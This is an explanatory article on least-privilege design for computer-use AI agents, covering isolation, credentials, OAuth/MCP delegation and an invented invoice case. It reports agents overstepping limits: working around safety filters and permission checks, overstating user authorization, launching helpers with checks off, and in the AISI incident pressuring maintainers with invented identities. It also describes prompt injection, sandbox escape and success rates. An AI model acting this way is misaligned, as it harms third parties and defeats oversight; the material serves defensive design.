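# Least-privilege design and credential control for computer-use AI agents

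## Computer-use agents and the authority they act with

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through a graphical interface, a command line or programming interfaces. A person describes a task in ordinary language, such as "file these receipts as expenses", and the agent opens programs, reads what they display, and clicks, types or runs commands until the task is done. These agents browse the web, edit documents, write code and fill in forms, often on the same desktop and with the same accounts that a person uses.

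The agent works in a loop. Software around the model takes a screenshot, or collects some other output, and passes it to the model with the task. The model picks the next action, the software carries it out, and the loop repeats. In *TClone*, Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) timed the parts of this loop for a research agent called Agent S3. Besides the screenshot and the action itself, they counted time for planning the action, turning the plan into an exact operation on the computer, reviewing progress, and judging whether the action had the intended effect.

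An agent can act through three kinds of interface. In a graphical interface, it uses mouse clicks and keystrokes to operate windows and buttons, as a person does. This works with almost any program, including old ones with no other interface, but the same click at the same coordinates may save a draft on one screen and send a payment on the next. On the command line, the agent types text commands, and one short line can delete a folder or upload it. A programming interface, or API, offers named operations with arguments, such as "create an invoice for supplier 12 for 480 dollars", which other software can check far more easily than a click.

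Computer-use products available in late 2026 range from OpenAI's Codex, which edits and runs code for software engineers, to Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which lets an agent work with a user's applications, browser, files and development tools. If the browser is already signed in to a mail account or an accounting system, an agent that controls the browser can use those accounts too, and its requests look to the service like ordinary requests from the customer. Running the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps its software apart from the physical one, does not reduce what those accounts can do.

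### Permissions, credentials and authority

A permission is a rule that allows an identity to perform an operation on a resource. For example, a permission might allow an employee to edit a particular folder. A credential is a secret that proves an identity or carries permissions. Passwords, tokens and keys are credentials, and so is a session cookie, which a browser sends to show a website that its user has already signed in. Anyone who holds a credential gets the permissions that come with it.

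An agent's authority is wider than its permissions. It is the full set of changes and disclosures the agent can cause with the access it has, such as making a payment, deleting a file or sending data to someone. For example, an agent that may read a customer list and open web pages can leak the list, although no rule permits it to do so.

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, describe how an agent can end up with more authority than the user intended. A user wants one particular summary sent to Alice. The agent gets a credential that allows sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. No step enforces the user's restriction, because permission to send mail covers any message to any address.

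The usual remedy is least privilege, one of the design principles for protecting stored information that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Later formulations add that a program should give up an extra right as soon as the action that needed it is over. Because a program cannot misuse a permission it does not have, the principle limits damage without anyone having to predict the cause.

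An agent on an ordinary desktop starts far from least privilege because it has ambient authority, meaning authority that comes from the account or environment a program runs in rather than from someone granting it for the task. According to Huang and colleagues, a typical desktop contains browser cookies, keys for logging in to remote machines, API tokens, code repositories, personal files and access to internal services. An agent that runs there inherits all of it, even if its task is only to rename a spreadsheet column.

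They also measured part of the excess. For tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work in desktop applications, they recorded which files and system calls Agent S3 used and which ones a person used for the same task. (A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for instance to open a file or a network connection.) The machine exposed more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. The agent and the person each used roughly a quarter of the calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than were available.

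This is good evidence that an operator could block an agent's access to most of the machine without losing anything on tasks like these. But it covers only the machine, not the accounts the agent uses. Approving a payment in a web application uses much the same system calls as reading the news in the same browser, so an agent restricted to the quarter of calls in use could still approve the payment. For office work, the accounts probably give the agent more unneeded authority than the machine does, and counting files doesn't reveal it.

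### The confused deputy

Excess permissions can do harm even when a program runs exactly as its programmers wrote it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it had the compiler write them to a file in the compiler's own directory and gave it permission to write to files there.

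The company's billing file sat in the same directory. One customer learned the file's name and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system found that the compiler had the license to write to the file and allowed it. The compiler overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

The customer had no right to access the billing file, but every check in this story passed because the operating system looked at the compiler's rights instead. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks it.

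Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found none of them adequate. The compiler could not be restricted to writing in the customer's directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. A list of sensitive file names would need an update whenever anyone added a file. The engineers added a system call that let the compiler specify whether it was using its own authority or the customer's, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. The rules for opening a file also grew until Hardy needed fourteen logical operators to write them down.

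He concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. His remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object named on it. With capabilities, the customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of typing its name. A customer without access to the billing file has no ticket for it, so he cannot start the attack.

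An agent with a user's login is in the compiler's position. The login gives it permission to act, and text in a web page or email that asks for some action can play the role of the file name. Wei and Xiong describe such an agent as a deputy whose judgment is generated, which makes the old problem worse. An engineer at Tymshare could find the places in the code where the compiler wrote files and label each with the right authority. An agent's model, however, receives the user's instructions, web pages and tool documentation as one long text and works out what to do from all of it.

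### Why the needs of a task are hard to state in advance

Least privilege depends on someone knowing what a program needs, which is a fair assumption for ordinary software. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses Android phones as an example. An app does a fixed set of things, its developer picks permissions from a list, the user sees them at installation, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent has no such code to check, because it works out its own steps while carrying out a plain-language request.

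Their example is a user asking a browser agent to comment "we're done" on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. A least-privilege policy for this request would let the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and would deny everything else in GitLab and in the user's browser session. The policy can't be written until the user makes the request, but it is easy enough to write then. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent has to read the issue and no longer needs to write. One safe course is to wipe the agent's memory and derive a new policy from the new request, but then the agent loses what it had learned. If it keeps its memory, the system must work out new permissions from material that includes text written by strangers.

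A second difficulty is that an agent's plan may require more authority than the task does. Wei and Xiong compare two ways of drafting the same report: the agent can write it locally from approved records, or it can send the records to an outside analysis service. Granting only the permissions that the second plan needs would still be excessive, because the first plan produces the report without disclosing anything. A policy that bases permissions on the agent's plan therefore lets the agent influence how much authority it receives.

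How much this matters depends on the job. Nobody can write the policy in advance for a general assistant that may get any request. A clerical task repeated every day is much closer to the Android app, because an administrator can list the effects the employer wants. Those effects hardly vary, even when the steps change because a website has a new layout or an invoice arrives in an odd format.

### Injected instructions, mistakes and overreach

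An agent may misuse its authority because an outsider steers it, because it makes a mistake, or because it goes further than its user asked in order to finish the job.

In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in content the agent reads, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. The text may be invisible to a person, such as white letters on a white web page. Agents need to follow some of the instructions they find while working, so developers cannot solve the problem by training models to ignore them all. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation has to change what the agent does, or the agent could never learn to use the tool. An agent summarizing one GitLab issue may also be right to read a second issue that the first depends on. The model has to judge where an instruction came from and how far it departs from the task, and models sometimes get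 this wrong.

Anthropic has published failure rates in some detail. VentureBeat reported the February 2026 rates for Claude Opus 4.6, which vary with the interface and the number of attempts an attacker gets. The Decoder reported later results for four models on a benchmark that counts attacks that succeed within 15 attempts, developed by the security firm Gray Swan.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Successful attacks | Reported by |
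|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
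| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% within the Gray Swan benchmark measures progress, but the drop from 17.8% to 2.0% does not, because the Opus 4.6 figures come from a different test. The Opus 4.6 rows also show that a single-attempt figure badly understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, since the success rate rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% after 200. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% by the 24th attempt. The lower measured rate suggests that some attacks almost never work on a given model while others succeed soon.

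The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios for browser agents, a figure from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated July 24. The result is impressive, but the sample is small. Even if the scenarios were drawn at random from all possible attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers also look for attacks that work rather than choosing them at random.

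The autumn releases were slightly more resistant to prompt injection. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the external benchmark for indirect injection. Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), by Digital Matters, quotes its launch page as saying that it ties Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate of any model on the Gray Swan benchmark. If the benchmark and the number of attempts stayed the same, both models' rates are at or below Opus 5's 2.0%. In *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Pogorelec (2026) also reported gains for the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work of the kind offices would automate first.

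Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection evaluation in the card, but was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that a user pastes into the prompt. Digital Matters offers a plausible reason why this route is hard to defend. When a tool fetches a web page, the system marks the text as a tool's result, so the model has a sign that it came from elsewhere. Pasted text, such as a supplier's email that an employee copies into the task description, arrives inside the user's own message, so the model has only the wording to go by.

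Researchers disagree about how reassuring an attack success rate near 2% is. Christodorescu and colleagues compare a model that refuses 99% of bad requests with the protection built into processors, which blocks a forbidden operation every time, and they note that an attacker needs only the remaining 1%. Wei and Xiong conclude that the fix belongs in the rules on what the agent may do, and that making models harder to fool will not be enough. The measured progress is real, and it is probably enough against a careless or one-time attacker. But a success rate measures only how often attacks work. The damage from a successful attack depends on the agent's authority, so it can be just as great with a better model that has the same login.

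Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. Huang and colleagues mention mistaken plans and made-up commands, which can overwrite a document, delete a directory or expose a credential just as a malicious instruction can. Models are improving in this respect too. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs, ignore explicit constraints or report unfinished tasks as complete. But a model that resists every hidden command can still make mistakes, such as picking the wrong row in a table, and none of the injection tests measures these.

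Overreach is different again, because the agent is pursuing the user's goal but by improper means. During internal use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, the model started helper agents with permission checks switched off. In these cases, which made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model was trying to finish the task rather than pursue a separate aim. But an agent produces many completions per task. If each task took fifty and the cases were spread evenly, they would affect at most about one task in 200. They probably cluster instead in tasks where something blocks the agent.

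Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given. In July, the company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during security tests, which suggests how large the problem could be.

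### An invented example: one supplier's invoices

Later sections return to the following invented case. A company buys from 40 suppliers and keeps a record for each in its accounting system. It wants an agent whose only task is to sign in to one supplier's web portal, download new invoices, and enter them in the accounting system as drafts. An employee then checks the drafts and pays the invoices.

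To save time, the company runs the agent under that employee's login. The login allows nine operations on every supplier record:

- view the record
- edit the contact details
- change the bank details
- create a draft invoice
- edit a draft
- delete a draft
- submit a draft for approval
- approve a payment
- export the payment history

Nine operations on 40 records make 360 combinations of operation and record. The chore needs two of them, viewing one supplier's record and creating drafts on it, and the other 358 are ambient authority.

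Each kind of failure could happen here. An attacker who can place a file on the portal might add a line of tiny print to an invoice, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that its record needs updating before the invoice is entered. Without any attacker, the agent might confuse two suppliers with similar names and enter an invoice on the wrong record. Or the accounting system might reject a draft because an older payment is still waiting for approval, and the agent might approve that payment to get the invoice in. In each case, the accounting system receives a valid request from a signed-in employee whose login permits the operation.

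## Isolating the host machine, and what isolation leaves open

The company in the invoice example could start by moving the agent off the employee's desktop and into an isolated environment. The computer that runs this environment is the host, and the isolation should prevent the agent's code from accessing the host's own files, programs and memory.

The four kinds of isolation in common use are operating-system sandboxes, containers, gVisor and virtual machines. They differ mainly in what happens when the isolated code makes a system call, which a program needs for nearly everything beyond calculating in its own memory. On an ordinary computer, the kernel, the core of the operating system, carries out the call and has full control of the machine. A bug in how the kernel handles a call can therefore give the calling program that control.

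### Operating-system sandboxes and containers

An operating-system sandbox is a set of rules that the host's own kernel enforces on a program. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for companies that run its agents, describes one such tool. When the agent's code tries to open a file, the call goes to the host kernel as usual, which checks the rules before opening the file or refusing. The tool also routes network traffic through a proxy, a program that relays connections and can refuse some of them.

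The agent's code still calls the host kernel, so a bug in any permitted system call can let it escape the sandbox. gVisor's developers, who offer an alternative, describe a program in such a sandbox as "only one system call away from host compromise". Stricter rules leave fewer calls to attack, but some programs need calls that do so many different things that nobody can write a tight rule for them.

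NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that many agent products sandbox only the commands that the agent types, while its file-editing tools, startup scripts and helper programs run outside the sandbox. An attacker who can change one of those scripts can escape the sandbox without exploiting a kernel bug.

A container gives a program a private view of the file system, the running processes and the network. The host kernel produces this view. All containers on the machine share that kernel, and their system calls go directly to it.

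Operators can block some system calls, and Docker, a popular container tool, blocks about 44 by default. It is hard to block many more without breaking software. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of 224 different calls for a typical Ubuntu Linux installation, compared with 15 for a trivial program.

Code can escape a container through a kernel bug, a bug in the container software or a setup mistake, such as giving the container privileges it doesn't need. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can exploit such weaknesses. They built 18 tasks around known flaws and ran each container inside a virtual machine so that an escape would do no damage. They gave each model a command line and the goal of reading a file outside the container.

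Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 escaped the sandbox in about half of their attempts. They did best on the easy tasks, which resembled common setup mistakes, and never solved a task at the two hardest difficulty levels. Many attempts cost around a dollar. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts, and all 14 of its failures involved a crashed sandbox.

The researchers planted the flaws, told the models to escape and left out monitoring, so these rates don't measure the odds of escape from a well-maintained system. But they show that a capable agent can exploit a known flaw, which makes an unpatched or carelessly configured container a poor place to run one. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat isolation by a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, as the minimum.

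### gVisor and virtual machines

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the agent's code and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and reimplements Linux in a programming language that prevents the most common kind of memory bug. If code inside asks for its process number, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and returns it without involving the host. Reading a file stored on the host does lead to a call to the host kernel, but gVisor makes that call itself and never passes on the original one. To get out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code.

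The sandboxes still share the host's processor and sometimes its files. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) explains that gVisor sandboxes that start from the same image may use the same stored files. Without escaping its sandbox, code can infer which of these files are in the host's memory by timing its own access to them, which hints at what other sandboxes have been doing.

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, the guest kernel, which handles system calls from the agent's code instead of the host kernel. When the guest kernel uses a simulated disk or network card, the processor pauses the guest and hands control to the hypervisor, and a program on the host called the virtual machine monitor does the reading or sending. To reach the host, code that has taken over the guest kernel still has to find a flaw in the monitor, the hypervisor or the parts of the host kernel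 they rely on.

A microVM is a small virtual machine that leaves less code to attack. Firecracker, the monitor that Agache and colleagues built at Amazon, has about 50,000 lines of code, while the general-purpose monitor QEMU has more than 1.4 million. Firecracker simulates only a handful of devices, while QEMU simulates more than 40, and a wrapper restricts Firecracker to 24 system calls plus a short list of device commands. Amazon uses Firecracker to run code from many customers on shared machines. According to *SideKernel* (2026), the commercial agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox use it too.

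Researchers still find ways to escape from virtual machines. In August 2026, Vercel offered $1 million in prizes for breaking the isolation of its sandbox. *PwnEscape* (Yibelo, 2026) describes how the security firm pwn.ai got from a guest to the host through a bug in the host kernel's networking code, without any flaw in the hypervisor. It was the only finding that Vercel rated critical. *Linux patches PwnEscape KVM vulnerability* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported the fix in October. *Januscape* (Krčmář) covers another guest-to-host flaw, which Hyunwoo Kim found in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. One critical finding from a contest of that size is a good result for microVMs, but their operators still have to patch hosts quickly.

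Security engineers disagree on whether virtual machines are stronger than gVisor. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to anything that shares the host kernel, but says its guarantees may be weaker than those of full virtualization. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that the code virtual machines use to simulate devices can be more complex than a simple system call, and that a bug there is just as dangerous. Anthropic rates both as excellent "with correct setup". Both keep the agent's code from calling the host kernel directly, so moving from a container to either one probably matters more than which one is chosen.

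### What isolation costs

In its guide, Anthropic rates the performance overhead of each technology and gives figures for gVisor and Firecracker.

| Technology | Overhead | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Very low | None given |
| Container | Low | None given |
| gVisor | Medium to high | About 0% on pure computation; simple system calls about 2 times slower; heavy opening and closing of files up to 10 to 200 times slower |
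| Virtual machine | High | Firecracker starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory |

gVisor's slowdown on files would hurt an agent that builds large programs, which involves opening thousands of small files. It matters much less to an agent that spends most of its time waiting for its model. In the healthcare deployment that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while a model call took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Even the slowest connection setup thus added at most 1% to the fastest model call.

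Firecracker's start time is also shorter than a single model call of that kind, so speed is a weak reason to keep an office agent in a container. But Firecracker's figures don't apply to every microVM. Docker, for example, uses a different monitor for its agent sandboxes, with its own overhead. Agache and colleagues reported in 2020 that Firecracker could not boot Windows without significant changes, so an agent that has to operate a Windows accounting program may need a heavier virtual machine.

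### Openings that operators make on purpose

A completely sealed machine would be useless, because an agent has to receive work and return results. Ghosh (2026) observes in *Tracekit Box* that a coding agent needs a network, credentials and a way to hand back its work, and that each of these is also a way to do harm.

Docker's agent sandboxes are a well-documented example. Each agent runs in its own microVM, where it has full administrator rights, and Docker lists what crosses the boundary in each direction. The main opening for files is the workspace, the folder the agent works on. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes three ways to provide it:

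- With a direct mount, the agent edits the user's real folder, and each change appears on the host at once.
- In clone mode, the agent can read the real folder but edits a private copy, and the user decides which changes to take over.
- A mountless sandbox gets no working folder from the host.

A direct mount lets an agent affect the host without escaping. A software project contains files that run automatically when a programmer saves a version, builds the program or opens the folder in an editor. If the agent changes one of these files, it later runs on the host with the programmer's permissions. Some of them don't appear in the usual list of changes, so Docker tells users to check them separately and to treat the agent's edits like those of an untrusted contributor.

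With a direct mount, the agent can even change files outside the folder if the folder contains hard links to them. A hard link is a second name for a file stored elsewhere. Clone mode prevents such changes, but the agent can still read files in the folder, including a password file that the programmer has excluded from the project's version history.

Sandboxes can also share a store of skills, which are instructions and scripts for particular jobs. If one sandbox can write to the store, its agent can change instructions that an agent in another sandbox later follows. A successful attack on one agent can then spread to the other through the store, even though their microVMs remain separate.

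Docker sends outgoing connections through a proxy on the host, which blocks destinations that aren't on an allowlist. Some default entries are broad, including one that covers many Google services besides its AI ones. Local tool servers, which give the agent extra functions, run outside the microVM, on the host and with the host's permissions.

By default, Docker also connects the sandbox to the program on the host that holds the user's keys for logging in to remote machines. The keys never enter the microVM, but any process inside it, including the agent, can have that program use them to log in to a remote server.

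The invoice agent doesn't need most of these openings. It takes invoices from one website and enters them in another, so it could run in a sandbox with no mounts, shared skills, local tools or access to login keys. But it does need network access to reach both websites.

### Effects inside the machine and effects outside

A short formula expresses the difference between protecting the host and limiting the agent:

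Possible effects = L ∪ (S ∩ N)

L is the set of effects inside the machine where the agent runs, such as deleting a file. S is the set of effects that outside services will accept from the agent, with or without its credentials. N is the set of effects the agent can reach over the network. The agent can change something in an outside service only if it can connect to the service and the service accepts the request, so its possible outside effects are S ∩ N. The union L ∪ (S ∩ N) adds these to the local effects.

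Moving the agent from the employee's desktop to a virtual machine shrinks L from everything the employee's account can do there to the guest and whatever the operator shares with it. S stays the same if the operator signs the agent in to the same accounts, because the services check the login and not the kind of machine. N stays the same unless the operator also restricts the network.

In the invoice example, counting only the accounting system, S contains the 360 combinations of operation and record that the employee's login allows. All 360 are also in N, because the agent must reach the accounting system to do its job. So S ∩ N has 360 members whether the agent runs on the desktop or in a microVM.

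Suppose a forged invoice announces a change of bank in tiny print, and the agent obeys it. Inside the microVM, the agent opens the supplier's record in the browser, types the new account number and clicks "Save". The browser's system calls go to the guest kernel, which passes the data to a simulated network card. The monitor on the host forwards the encrypted data like any other traffic. The accounting system receives the valid session cookie of an employee who may edit bank details and stores the new number on its own server.

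The microVM has worked as designed throughout. Deleting it removes the browser and the downloaded invoice, but the supplier's bank details stay changed, and the next payment goes to the attacker.

Developers of isolation software acknowledge this limit. gVisor's project description warns against confusing it with tools that "limit the scope of access for a service". Ghosh's system goes further than most because its microVM has no network card and the host decides whether to allow each connection. But Ghosh states that the system does not evaluate what the agent sends to an approved destination.

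The three sets can also grow during a task. An agent that opens an account on a website adds to S whatever the account allows. An agent that escapes from its virtual machine adds the host to L, and any credentials it finds there add to S. The formula gives the range of possible damage but not the likelihood of any effect.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, agents inside intact virtual machines took actions against real people and organizations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was comparing two simulated networks on which agents try to solve a security challenge, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It tested seven models in 122 runs, using virtual machines to separate the agents from its other systems. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

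| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five, although most of the actions were part of a sustained effort by a single agent. That agent apparently mistook a public software project for part of the challenge. It tried to get malicious code into the project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainers, one of whom rejected the code. Agents also sent harmful material to individuals, and one left messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

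AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. On July 28, its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In the formula's terms, L stayed inside the guest while N covered most of the internet. S included everything that public services accept from anyone, such as opening an account, proposing a change to a software project or sending a message. None of the actions AISI describes required the institute's credentials, so hiding those credentials from the agents would not have prevented them. Restricting network access to the tools the agents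 needed would probably have prevented most of the actions.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off, as it does when measuring the most a model can do. Some task descriptions contained errors that led the agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules, and the agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. AISI cannot say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. But the errors don't explain all the rule-breaking, because in some runs the agents broke the rules even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

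Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network. He found the attacks unsurprising given the unrestricted network and missing filters. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the research group Apollo Research, is more worried. He sees agents from several developers choosing useful routes that their operators had not authorized, which suggests to him that the problem is hard to remove through training.

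Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, distinguishes AISI's case from others that summer. AISI connected test systems to the internet deliberately, whereas Anthropic and Meta did so by accident and OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment. Martin sees the lack of monitoring as the common failure.

The one-in-five rate is weak evidence of how an invoice agent would behave, because nobody has asked that agent to hack anything and it normally runs with the filters on. But it would have the same route to the outside. An agent with an open network connection can act on any service or person that accepts its requests, however strong the virtual machine is.

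### Why the other controls depend on isolation

Isolation still prevents a large class of harm. If an agent in a virtual machine runs a destructive command, the command destroys the guest, which the operator can rebuild. Malicious code the agent downloads can't read other files on the host or persist there, as long as the boundary holds and no shared folder carries the code across. The agent also can't reach credentials that stay on the employee's desktop, such as the cookie for a private mail account.

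Isolation also protected a member of the public during the AISI incident, who suspected that the agent's code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison reproduces, the agent briefly had access to that environment. Without the isolation, it could have had access to the person's own computer.

The other controls on an agent work only if the agent can't tamper with them. A service that holds passwords, a filter on outgoing traffic and an audit log are ordinary programs and files, so an agent with administrator rights on the same machine could read the passwords from the service's memory, switch off the filter or edit the log. Checks inside the agent's own software are no substitute for isolation. NVIDIA points out that once a command starts another program, the agent software can no longer observe or control that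 program.

Ghosh's system avoids this by keeping the passwords, the filter and the log on the host. Since the microVM has no network card, every connection has to pass through the host's checks. But an agent that escaped the microVM could then attack the other controls as well as reach the host's files. This is a good reason to use strong isolation even when most of the agent's authority lies in its online accounts. In Ghosh's first version, the program that approves and signs each action runs on the same host as the microVM. Ghosh notes that stronger assurance would require a witness on another machine.

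## Separate identities and narrow, expiring permissions

Inside the microVM, the invoice agent still had all 360 combinations of operation and record. To reduce that number, the company has to change what the accounting system accepts from the agent. The company can create a separate account for the agent or issue a delegated token, which gives the agent part of the employee's access and identifies both the agent and the employee.

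### Three ways to give an agent access

| | User's own login | Separate account for the agent | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the service sees | The employee | The agent | The employee, with the agent acting for them |
| What the company can restrict | Nothing, unless it restricts the employee too | The account's role, as finely as the service allows | The operations, service and duration of each grant, and sometimes the records |
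| What the company can revoke | The employee's sessions or password, which also interrupts the employee | The whole account, which stops every task that uses it | One grant, without affecting the employee or other tasks |

Letting an agent share an employee's login is quick to set up. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern but warns of gaps in accountability. If a payment turns out to be wrong, the accounting system's records name the employee even if the agent made it. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them.

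Tying an agent's access to its user matters because a shared account can expose data that the user isn't allowed to see. If 20 employees share one agent account, and each is allowed to see only two of the 40 suppliers, the account needs access to all 40 to serve everyone. Any employee can then ask the agent about the other 38, and the accounting system allows the request because it checks only the agent's account. The agent is then a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. A separate account is safer for an agent with one fixed job, such as entering one supplier's invoices.

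A delegated token avoids the problem but is less useful to computer-use agents, because it works with programming interfaces, while websites normally expect a session cookie from a full login. If the supplier's portal has no programming interface, the best option is probably a separate portal account that can only download invoices. Consumer websites are harder still. NIST notes that when a person has shared their login with an agent, a business may be unable to tell the two apart, and that work on credentials that tie an agent to its user is at an early stage.

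### A delegated grant, step by step

OAuth is the usual standard for delegating access to online services. Under OAuth, an authorization server checks who the user is and issues the tokens. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools, builds on OAuth, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the rules as of July 28. Suppose the accounting system has an MCP server, a program that offers agents operations such as "create draft". A grant for one supplier's invoices could then work like this:

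1. Request: The agent's software contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and lists the scopes it requires. (A scope is the part of a token that lists which operations it permits.)
2. Consent: The software opens the authorization server's page in a browser. The employee signs in there and approves the request, so the software never handles the password.
3. Scope: The authorization server returns a one-time code, and the software trades it for an access token with the approved scopes.
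4. Audience: The token names the MCP server it is for. Other MCP servers must reject it, so a dishonest one that receives the token can't use it elsewhere.
5. Expiry: The access token stops working after a set time, perhaps 15 minutes.
6. Refresh: If the authorization server also issued a refresh token, the software can use it to get a new access token without asking the employee again.
7. Exchange: For a smaller job, such as looking up an order number, the software trades its token for one that only permits viewing.
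8. Hand-over: The software gives this narrower token to a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the work. The token names the sub-agent as the one acting for the employee.

The MCP rules cover the steps up to refresh. The OAuth standard RFC 8693 describes the token exchange and has a field for the party acting for the user. It leaves the new token's permissions to the authorization server, so the operator has to configure that server to issue only tokens with narrower permissions.

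If the consent page opens in a browser that a computer-use agent controls, the agent can click "Allow" itself. The employee should therefore approve grants in a browser outside the agent's environment.

Expiry protects mainly against theft. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens to limit the harm from leaks, and it requires a new refresh token at each renewal for software that cannot store a secret securely. But an agent that obeys a malicious instruction can change a bank account number in seconds, before the token expires. The agent can also use a refresh token to get new access tokens, so its access can continue after a 15-minute access token expires.

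The same rules forbid an MCP server from forwarding the agent's token to another service. If the accounting server needs data from a bank, it has to get its own token from the bank.

MCP makes all of this optional. Its rules also exempt tool servers that run on the user's machine and communicate directly with the agent's software. Those servers take their credentials from the environment, so they run on ambient authority.

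### Why delegation may only narrow authority

A sub-agent should never have more authority than the agent that gave it the work. Wei and Xiong prove that a simple rule guarantees this. Call the set of effects that the user's original grant permits C₀, and the sets that later grants in the chain permit C₁, C₂ and so on. If each hand-over may remove effects but never add any, then

Cₙ ⊆ … ⊆ C₁ ⊆ C₀

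and no chain of hand-overs, however long, can produce an effect outside the original grant. A hand-over may also add conditions, such as an earlier expiry, but may not drop any.

The proof assumes that something verifies the credential before every action and that the credential specifies the permitted effects. Ordinary scopes often aren't that specific. The mail permission, for example, covers any recipient.

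The rule doesn't limit what sub-agents do in total either. If a user permits one purchase and the agent lets two sub-agents make one purchase each, neither sub-agent has more authority than the agent had, but together they can make two purchases. Preventing this takes a shared count that each sub-agent must update before buying anything.

Checking long chains of hand-overs can be quick. Wei and Xiong cite tests of a system called cA2A in which verifying 5,400 generated chains took about 0.22 milliseconds per hand-over. They see the lack of a shared vocabulary for permitted effects as the real obstacle.

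A sub-agent should also use the narrow token that came with the request. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a confused-deputy attack in which one agent sends instructions to another, which then does something the user's task never required. If the second agent acts with its own broader permissions, the first agent's narrow token does not limit what the second agent can do.

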